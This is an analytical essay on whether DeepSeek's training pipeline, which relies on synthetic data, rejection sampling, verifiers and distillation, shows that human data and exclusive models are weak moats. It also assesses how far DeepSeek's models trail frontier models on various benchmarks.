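# DeepSeek's training methods as evidence that synthetic data can produce near-frontier language models

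## How language models are trained, and the argument drawn from DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its models have come close to the best American ones, and it reports training them partly on synthetic data, which is material produced by a model or program rather than a person. Many readers concluded from this that developers can do without expensive human data and that little stops others from catching up with the leading companies. Whether that follows depends a good deal on which data was used at each stage of training.

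### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Pre-training is the first stage and by far the largest. Developers collect an enormous body of text, such as web pages and books, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about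 0.7 for that token, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. This stage can run to trillions of tokens because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label them.

The result is a base model. It has learned a great deal of grammar, many facts and even patterns of argument, because these help with prediction, but it only continues text. It may answer a question, or it may add three more, as if continuing a list of questions on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

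Post-training is everything that comes afterwards, and it consists mainly of two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers pair prompts with desired answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm makes the well-rated ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second model that has learned to rate answers, or from a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer, for instance by matching it to a reference solution or running code against tests.

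SFT needs a complete written answer for every prompt, whereas RL needs only a way to judge answers the model has produced. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper on DeepSeek's best-known model, say that RL therefore needs much less human annotation. They also argue that a model trained to imitate human solutions cannot easily surpass them.

### What people traditionally supplied

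The standard pattern for post-training comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that Ouyang and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write example answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's competing answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers. This last step used no new human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

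People also wrote the prompts. Most came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model. The contractors wrote the first ones, because customers seldom typed instructions into the original GPT-3.

This small amount of data had a large effect. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both groups were judging how helpful the answers were on the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers made, so their preferences don't show that the smaller model knew more. Still, the results made human-labelled data (answers, corrections or ratings that people produce specifically to train a model) look worth paying for, because a modest amount, though slow to produce, had a great influence on whether anyone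 would want to use the model.

So people contributed to training at two points. They wrote the trillions of tokens of pre-training text, nearly always for some other purpose, and a much smaller number were paid to write or rank answers.

### DeepSeek and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with registered capital of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, and has said that most of his top researchers were fresh graduates of leading Chinese universities, according to a profile in Fortune (2025). The company's main models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. The training data are another matter. DeepSeek did not publish them even with the peer-reviewed account of R1, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) noted, and outsiders therefore depend heavily on the company's own descriptions. The models that matter most are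 these:

- December 2024: V3, with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token (a design known as a mixture of experts). Guo and colleagues give its pre-training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. They use the name V3-Base for the model as it stood after pre-training, and V3 for the one that had also gone through SFT and RL.
- January 2025: R1-Zero and R1, both built on V3-Base. These are reasoning models, which write out their working, a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer.
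- December 2025: V3.2, which can use tools in the course of its reasoning. The date is the one in Doolpa's *DeepSeek V4 Preview Released* (2026).
- April 2026: a preview of V4, which DeepSeek (2026) announced on the 24th in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. The finished V4-Pro followed in August, as Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) reported.
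- September and October 2026: V4.1-Flash. In its September announcement, *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek (2026) described a new architecture with 552 billion parameters and began phasing out V4-Pro in its favour. An update on 17 October improved coding and agent tasks, in which a model plans and carries out work with tools. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) treats it as a revision of the September model and not as a new family.

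R1-Zero was trained differently from the other models, and much of the later argument refers back to it. Guo and colleagues trained it from V3-Base using RL on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, without any SFT. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Although this training included no demonstrations of reasoning, the model's traces grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its steps and try alternatives. It also wrote traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as general writing.

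DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 by adding more training steps. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied RL. Next it used rejection sampling, generating several answers to each prompt and keeping only those that passed a check, and ran another round of SFT on reasoning and non-reasoning data together. It ended with a second stage of RL, partly using reward models.

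By 2026 the sequence had changed again. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each by SFT and then RL. It then merges them into a single model by on-policy distillation. Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In the on-policy kind, the student writes the text and is trained to match the token probabilities that the teachers, here DeepSeek's own specialists, assign to it.

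### The reception of R1

R1 upset investors before most of them could have read the paper. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion in value in one day, a record according to Project Syndicate (2025). Part of the shock was that DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, which made the American companies' enormous budgets seem unnecessary. Liang had already told an interviewer that more investment does not necessarily lead to more innovation, since otherwise large companies would do all the innovating.

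The other part of the argument was about the role of people in training. Ben Thompson (2025), in his newsletter Stratechery, thought R1-Zero a bigger deal than R1, because it took the "human feedback" out of reinforcement learning from human feedback and still produced a model that reasoned. He added that R1's existence showed OpenAI had nothing special that others could not replicate. *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), from ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known test of reasoning, finds that labels from human experts are unnecessary for accurate reasoning where answers are easy to verify, but still necessary for reasoning across a wider range of subjects. This claim is narrower than the heading of the section it appears in, "R1-Zero removes the human bottleneck". An article in Fortune (6 February 2025) likewise named the removal of human evaluators as DeepSeek's big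 innovation in reinforcement learning. It also quoted Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face, who had seen people successfully apply the training method to a range of other models.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed in a remark reproduced by Willison (2025) on 28 January that about 800,000 samples of good reasoning were enough to turn other models into reasoning models, and that anyone could now draw such samples from R1. A commentary in Fortune (2025) on 31 January said that everyone was working from essentially the same playbook, and predicted that price wars would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Nvidia. By April the idea had reached the US Congress, where the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told a House subcommittee in written testimony that DeepSeek's models performed comparably to leading American ones while needing far less hardware, power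 and "data annotation labor" (Stoyanovich, 2025).

Thompson was impressed, but thought it likely that V3 had learned partly from the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He did not claim to know this, but said it would be odd if it were not true.

### The argument in premises

None of these people set out the full argument step by step. Put together, what they said comes to roughly this:

1. DeepSeek's models were near-frontier, that is, within a small and stated distance of the best publicly available models of their time, in benchmark score or in months.
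2. Model-generated data, and not human labelling, did the decisive work in getting them there.
3. That data did not depend on the frontier models of rival companies.
4. Other developers can repeat the method.

Conclusion: human data and exclusive models are weak moats, a moat being an advantage that keeps competitors from matching a company's product.

The argument needs Premise 1 because cheaply imitating a mediocre model would have surprised nobody. The premise should include a number for the model's performance and a date, since a model that matches the best in January may be well behind by summer.

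Premise 2 is a causal claim, and it is hard to establish because DeepSeek changed many things at once. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, credit the success of V3 and R1 to a more efficient attention mechanism, a refined mixture of experts, predicting several tokens at a time, designing algorithms and hardware together, and the RL and SFT methods. Most of these have nothing to do with where the data came from, so even if the models trained on generated data, that may not be why they are good.

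If the third premise is false, and DeepSeek's models learned a good part of what they know from the outputs of, say, OpenAI's models, then human data were necessary after all. OpenAI paid for the data, and DeepSeek benefited indirectly. That would undo the part of the conclusion about human data. It would, if anything, strengthen the part about exclusive models, because a company that sells access to its model would also be giving competitors the means to copy it. Thompson saw it this way, with the leading companies paying to advance the frontier and everyone else benefiting without paying. DeepSeek's researchers deny that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

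Whether premise 4 holds depends largely on what "the method" includes. Adding reasoning to a strong base model that someone else has released is easier than doing everything DeepSeek did, including pre-training. The examples Tunstall and Clark had in mind were of the easier kind.

Premise 2 also has a strong and a weak version, and people conflate them. The strong version is that synthetic data can replace human text, including the trillions of tokens used in pre-training. The weak version is that it can replace most human labelling after pre-training, while pre-training itself still relies on human-written text. The strong version covers far more data. InstructGPT's contractors dealt with tens of thousands of prompts, while V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

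Guo and colleagues assert something close to the weak version. They argue that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. Thompson's point about human feedback and Stoyanovich's about annotation labour are also claims about post-training. The ARC Prize analysis forecasts the strong version. It predicts that training on data generated by models and checked by verifiers will eventually eclipse pre-training on human data, provided that developers can first get past the need for human experts' reasoning.

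If the weak version is true, a stock of contractors' demonstrations and rankings loses much of its value. A large, well-filtered collection of human writing loses its value only if the strong version is true as well.

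## What counts as synthetic data

Both versions of Premise 2 depend on what "synthetic" means, and people use the word differently. For example, DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, "without incorporating any synthetic data", but adds that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. The two statements are compatible only if "synthetic" means text that DeepSeek generated or added on purpose.

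Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use a much broader definition. They call training material synthetic if an automated pipeline produced it, so rewards, preference ratings and checked answers all count, even where people wrote the questions. They note that in much of the literature the term covers only model-written text. The broad definition suits DeepSeek better, since much of what it generates is tests and scores, but it groups very different things together. It helps to distinguish them by who wrote the material and where any information new to the model in training came from.

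### Kinds of generated data

Some model-written text gets into training data by accident. People post chatbot answers on websites, and crawlers collect them along with everything else. A new model trained on these answers can learn what the old model knew, and perhaps a little from people's judgement about which answers were worth posting. DeepSeek now tries to remove some of this material. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company filtered batches of auto-generated and templated pages out of that model's training data to reduce the risk of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train on model-written text. For its September 2026 model, DeepSeek also removed poor machine translations and the outputs of less capable models, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls "implicit duplication" because they mostly reword existing information.

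Developers also reword text deliberately. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a small model to rewrite web pages, either in a clean, encyclopaedia-like style or as questions and answers. The same model also wrote textbook chapters from an outline, with no source page. The rewritten pages take their facts from the human-written originals, while the model supplies the wording and arrangement and sometimes introduces errors. Because the textbook chapters have no source page, their facts come from the model's parameters, and another model can learn from them only what the generator had already learned.

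DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect about 600,000 reasoning examples for R1. A model wrote these answers, but the new information comes from selecting which ones to keep. That information comes from whoever worked out the reference solution if the verifier compares answers with one, or from how the code behaves if the verifier runs it.

When a model learns from a stronger model's answers, the information comes from the teacher, whether or not anyone checks the answers. The teacher may be another model from the same company. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples and used an internal version of R1 to generate the reasoning data, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, it used an older model, V2.5, and had human annotators check the answers for accuracy. V2.5 probably had few facts to teach V3-Base, but it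 could show the newer model what an answer should look like.

Models can write the tasks and tests as well. For R1, DeepSeek gathered 7,655 programming problems from the competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which don't publish their test cases. It had V2.5 write programs that generated candidate tests. It then discarded tests that rejected solutions known to be correct, and kept those that exposed faults in solutions known to be wrong. A model wrote these tests, but DeepSeek relied on solutions that programmers had submitted to the sites to tell which tests were good. Some of the logic puzzles in R1's training were also synthetic. A program can generate such a puzzle and work out the answer from its rules.

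DeepSeek took this much further with later models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that an automated agent built 1,827 task environments for V3.2, each with its own tools and tasks. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek defined a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and trained the model to construct better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

A model can also produce ratings, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers four times each, with the order of the answers randomised. DeepSeek then averaged the results and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. These ratings reflect V3's judgement, which comes from the preferences it learned in training.

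Such ratings are risky if the judge learns from its own verdicts. Li and colleagues had a judge model infer what standards a reply should meet, and repeatedly retrained it on its verdicts. It accepted fewer replies each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies had not changed.

### Two meanings of distillation

The press often uses "distillation" to mean training on a teacher model's text, but in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used it to mean training a small model to match a large one's probabilities. An image classifier assigns a probability to every category. Given a picture of a BMW, it may assign "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still one many times higher than that of "carrot". An ordinary label ("BMW") doesn't include these relative probabilities. If the teacher gives category k the probability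 q(k) and the student gives it p(k), the student learns by reducing −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over all categories. With an ordinary label, q is 1 for the right category and 0 for the rest, so the formula reduces to the usual −log p for the right category.

The extra information can help a lot. On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 errors when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. In another run, they removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had learned about them only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they corrected the smaller network's tendency to assign 3s too low a probability and used the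 test set to choose the size of the correction.

The other meaning also comes from research. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) tested both methods on machine translation. In the first, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. In the second, the teacher translated the training sentences and the student trained on those translations as if people had written them. The second method did better on English to German and about equally well on Thai to English. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) still treats both as standard forms of distillation, and describes the teacher's translations as a synthetic dataset. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the popular usage inaccurate. That is correct under the original definition, but researchers have used "distillation" more loosely for a decade.

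The two methods are also closer mathematically than they look. Kim and Rush point out that training on text sampled from the teacher reduces, on average, the same quantity as matching the teacher's probabilities over whole sequences. But a sampled token is only one draw from the teacher's distribution, while the probabilities give the whole distribution, so a student that sees only text will tend to need more of it.

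The distinction matters most for Premise 3. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a blog survey, points out that customers of a closed model receive its text but not its probabilities, which rules out the 2015 method. A company accused of distilling a rival's closed model is therefore accused of training on text that the model generated, which may include reasoning as well as final answers. DeepSeek can use probabilities from its own models, and it did so for V4.1-Flash, whose training ended with on-policy distillation from more than 40 teachers.

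### Why checked answers can teach a model something

A model can improve by training on its own answers if a checker identifies which ones are correct. Suppose it gets a certain question right 20% of the time and makes 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for each question in training R1-Zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%, and on average 3.2 are correct. A perfect checker keeps only the correct attempts, and training on those makes the model more likely to give an answer that it could already produce, but not reliably.

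If the checker also passes 5% of wrong answers, it keeps the 3.2 right answers and, on average, 0.64 wrong ones, so about 83% of the kept set is correct, compared with 20% before filtering. If the model is right with probability p and the checker passes every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, the correct share of the kept set is p / (p + (1 − p)f). This share falls quickly as questions get harder. At p = 2%, the same checker leaves a set that is 29% correct, and 16 attempts produce at least one right answer 28% of the time.

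A stricter checker can also discard right answers. Suppose it passes only 1% of wrong answers but rejects half of the right ones. For the original question, the kept set is then 93% correct, but it contains half as many right answers, and the chance of keeping at least one right answer falls from 97% to 81%. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines this trade-off between accuracy and quantity in linear regression, a much simpler setting than a language model.

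The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the model has a 20% chance of getting this particular question right. A model could also average 20% by always getting the same fifth of the questions right and always missing the rest, and then 16 attempts would be no better than one. R1-Zero began at 15.6% on AIME, a competition for American high-school students, and an average like that could come from any mixture of the two patterns. The second assumption is that a wrong answer seldom passes. About 22,000 of the science questions in R1's reinforcement learning were multiple-choice, with four to eight options, and the reward depended only on the option chosen. A model guessing among four options would be rewarded a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning it had written.

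Li and colleagues describe the checker's role using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much information A gives about B. Let X be the truth about the task, D the training data and Z the trained model. If nothing else enters the process, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D), so the model can't contain more information about the task than its data did. An outside signal S, such as a verifier or a fixed teacher, raises the limit to I(X; D) + I(X; S | D), where the added term is the information S provides about the task beyond what is in the data. They conclude that generated data improves a model only when there is such a signal.

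Training a model on its own outputs adds no new information, but it may still improve the model's skill. By the end of its training, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME with single answers and 86.7% with a form of voting among several of its own answers, without being told which were correct. A model could presumably improve by training on its own majority answers, because voting makes information already in the model easier to use. The data processing inequality does imply that such gains must run out.

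Gains from a verifier have a limit too. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds, in both theory and experiments, that filtering helps at first, but that over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's knowledge. If the verifier is biased, the model moves away from the truth. A model can safely converge on a competition's answer key, but perhaps not on another model's opinion of an essay.

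### Hard cases

The answers R1-Zero wrote during training should count as synthetic data, because a model generated them and they changed its parameters. They never formed a dataset in the usual sense, since DeepSeek scored each answer, used it to adjust the model, and then had no further use for it. With 32 questions per step, 16 answers to each and 10,400 steps, R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million of its own answers. Wrong answers also had an effect, since the algorithm made them less likely, whereas rejection sampling throws them away.

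A competition problem with a model-written solution is harder to classify, because people and a model both contributed to it. Almost all of its text is synthetic. The mathematics problems in R1's reinforcement learning averaged 122 tokens, while the mathematics examples in its fine-tuning set averaged about 6,100, which suggests that the problem makes up about 2% of the length. People contributed far more than 2% of the information, however, since someone had to devise a problem worth solving and establish the correct answer. The example is best described as a human question with a synthetic answer and a human check. Calling all of it synthetic is fair only if one also notes that the check relied on an answer people supplied.

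R1-Zero generated the reasoning traces for some of R1's first fine-tuning examples, and DeepSeek filtered them for correct answers. Annotators rewrote some in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote others following those examples, and people checked the results. An edited trace is both synthetic and human-labelled, because its reasoning came from a model and its style from a person. Using more synthetic data therefore doesn't have to mean using less human-labelled data.

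A model that trains on enough web pages containing ChatGPT's answers has undergone a little distillation from ChatGPT, in Kim and Rush's sense, even if nobody intended it. The training algorithm raises the probability of each next token in the same way, regardless of who wrote it or how it got into the data. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add OpenAI's outputs to the last part of V3-Base's pre-training. If so, it is reasonable to say that DeepSeek didn't set out to copy a rival.

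### The verdict on DeepSeek

How much synthetic data DeepSeek used for its early models depends on which definition one picks:

| What counts as synthetic | V3-Base's pre-training text | R1-Zero's training | R1's fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the developer generated and saved as a dataset | None, by DeepSeek's account | Little or none | Most of the answers |
| Any text written by a model | Some, amount unknown | All of the answers | Most of the answers |
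| Anything from an automated pipeline | Some, amount unknown | Answers, rewards and some puzzles | Most of the answers, and some of the verdicts on them |
| Only material with no human question, answer or check behind it | Little, if any | Some puzzles at most | Very little |

R1-Zero therefore learned to reason either with hardly any synthetic data or entirely from its own synthetic answers, depending on the definition. The weak version of Premise 2 looks well supported under the two middle definitions but poorly supported under the strictest, because people had written most of the problems and established the correct answers. They had mostly done so for exams, competitions and software projects rather than to train DeepSeek's models, so it is much safer to claim that DeepSeek needed little human labelling than that it needed little human data. None of the definitions supports the strong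 version for V3-Base, unless the unknown share of model-written web text was very large.

More of the recent models' training meets the strictest definition. For some of V3.2's tasks, DeepSeek generated both the environment and the prompt. For V4.1-Flash, it kept the training algorithms unchanged and credits "essentially all" of the post-training gains to better synthesized data and environments. Yet even these pipelines start from human activity. DeepSeek built the coding tasks from public software repositories and from sessions in which employees and outside partners used its models, and it modelled many of the simulated tools on interfaces that appeared in such users' data.

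The proportions for V4 are unknown. The *DeepSeek-V4* model card says only that the research team produced question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically", and that a small portion may be based on user input.

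## How close DeepSeek's models came to the frontier

Whether Premise 1 holds depends partly on whether one measures the gap to the best models in benchmark points or in months, because the same model can seem much closer by one measure than by the other.

### Points and months

The gap in points between two models' scores on the same test depends heavily on how hard the test is, because both models score near the maximum on an easy one. One example is Terminal-Bench, a series of tests in which an agent works through a computer's command line. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, V4-Pro solved 87.9% of the tasks in version 2.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 89.1%. On version 3.0, V4-Pro solved 11.8% and Opus 5 solved 43.3%.

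A gap in months is the time since a closed model (one available only through its developer) first reached the open model's score. Using an index designed to compare models over time, Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. Moonshot had offered access to it since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and measured on that day the gap would have been 52 days.

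A lag in months also does not show how fast the frontier is moving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI gives GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) a score of 159. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. The best score rose by about one point a month at first and then by about two, so a four-month lag in late 2026 meant roughly twice the difference in score as it did a year earlier.

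Neither measure counts models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka points out that the leading developers may have reached these scores earlier in private.

### R1 and o1 in January 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with o1-1217, the version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 from 17 December 2024, about a month before R1 came out.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1-1217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
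| AIME 2025 | The next year's problems, written after both models' training | about 75% | about 80% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, scored as a rating | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, answered from memory | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Most of these differences are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and R1's lead in 2024 and its deficit in 2025 are each less than two problems. Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, and a 32-point advantage means finishing ahead of the other contestant about 55% of the time. R1 had a higher rating than 96% of human participants. The gap on GPQA Diamond is about eight questions out of 198.

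SimpleQA is the exception, where o1 correctly answered over 50% more questions than R1. R1 matched o1 on tasks where DeepSeek could generate answers and check them, but fell well short where a model has to recall facts from its training. R1-Zero had already scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, so DeepSeek's later training steps didn't improve recall overall. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says that performance on knowledge tests depends largely on pre-training. The SimpleQA result therefore fits the weak version of Premise 2, which concerns only post-training, but doesn't support the strong version. It doesn't refute the strong version either, because o1 may have been a bigger model. OpenAI hasn't published o1's size, and *DeepSeek-V4* attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its having fewer parameters than V4-Pro.

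R1 also could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek acknowledged that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. The company said it had done little reinforcement learning on such work because the tests take so long to run.

On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind overall when it was released on 20 January 2025, which is the time since OpenAI had released its first o1 models on 12 September 2024. In competition mathematics, R1 was level with a model one month old. V3 had been further behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four benchmarks, with the best result of the period set to 100 on each. V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first released seven months earlier.

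### V4 in spring 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek inferred from this that the model trailed the frontier by about 3 to 6 months. The release dates make that estimate reasonable. When the V4 preview appeared on 24 April, the two models it beat were four to five months old, and the two ahead of it were about two months old. But the estimate covers only reasoning, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 the day before the preview.

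The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It chose its benchmarks in advance and weighted five domains equally. It combined the results with a method from educational testing that predicts the chance of success from a model's ability and a task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro received 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 received 999 and GPT-5.5 received 1260. On a task that V4-Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

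The lag varied enormously by domain:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
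| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |

V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics and nearly matched it in science, but was far behind on the tests in the last three rows. CAISI estimated its score on the hacking challenges from a subset of them.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But once CAISI had committed to its benchmarks, it couldn't pick others to suit the result, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond before relying on its setup.

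Epoch AI's average gap for 2026 is smaller, at four months and 8 points, but it covers the best open-weight models from any company. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 on the index in December 2025, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, which was released seven and a half months earlier. The confidence interval for V3.2 runs from 143 to 152, so the true lag could be considerably shorter or longer. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four months.

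*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity. It finds that V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

### V4.1-Flash and the current gap

DeepSeek made a bolder claim about V4.1-Flash in September 2026, saying that it could match closed frontier models on "the vast majority of benchmarks". DeepSeek's own results are more mixed. On the 17 benchmarks where it reports scores for Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or both, V4.1-Flash has the highest score on six and trails the better closed model on eleven, though sometimes by only a few points.

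DeepSeek's model does best on routine work with tools. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it solved 74.2% of the tasks, against 74.0% for Opus 5. On AutomationBench, which covers office workflows, it scored 54.8% against 50.3%. It trailed Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which contains scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, scoring 31.2% against 51.8%.

V4.1-Flash also still has the old weakness in knowledge, but tools can apparently make up for it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it answered 36.8% correctly without tools, compared with 56.3% for Opus 5. With tools, V4.1-Flash scored 63.9% and Opus 5 scored 63.6%. In much ordinary work, looking things up is a good substitute for remembering them. But the scores with tools are a less reliable measure of ability, because a model that can search the web may find published answers.

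Opus 5 was probably not the best closed model available either. Raschka's dates imply that Claude Fable 5.1 set a new record on his index around 1 September, over a week before V4.1-Flash came out.

Independent results put DeepSeek further behind the frontier. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave V4.1-Flash 40 points on its Intelligence Index at release, already more than V4-Pro, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). The October update scored 45 (Artificial Analysis, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*). Less than a week after that update, Willison listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, so the scores may not be perfectly comparable, but a revision is unlikely to account for the 13-point gap between the October update and Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in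 *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, likewise reported that early outside evidence pointed to good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

None of these sources gives V4.1-Flash's lag in months. The best open-weight model on Raschka's index on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three months behind, with 337 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 368. DeepSeek's lag is presumably longer. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch AI's index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the 6-7 month estimate in *The Epoch Brief* in October. In DeepSeek's own security tests, V4.1-Flash led the open models but scored 15.3% on ExploitGym, compared with 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

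### Are the models tuned to benchmarks?

Sceptics often say that well-known benchmarks overstate how good open models are. A developer can inflate its scores without cheating by generating many training tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. Synthetic data makes this easy, so the objection is particularly relevant to DeepSeek.

There is some good evidence that public benchmarks make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as models two months old, but on CAISI's suite, which included two held-out tests, it was closest to GPT-5, which was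 eight months old. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* argues that closed models also tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores.

But private tests are often harder than public ones. In CAISI's table, V4-Pro scores 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, and 44% on PortBench, a private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scores 73% and 41%. A simpler explanation than tuning is that both models are weaker than GPT-5.5 and SWE-Bench Verified is too easy to show by how much. For tuning to explain the drop, OpenAI must have tuned its small model to almost exactly the same degree.

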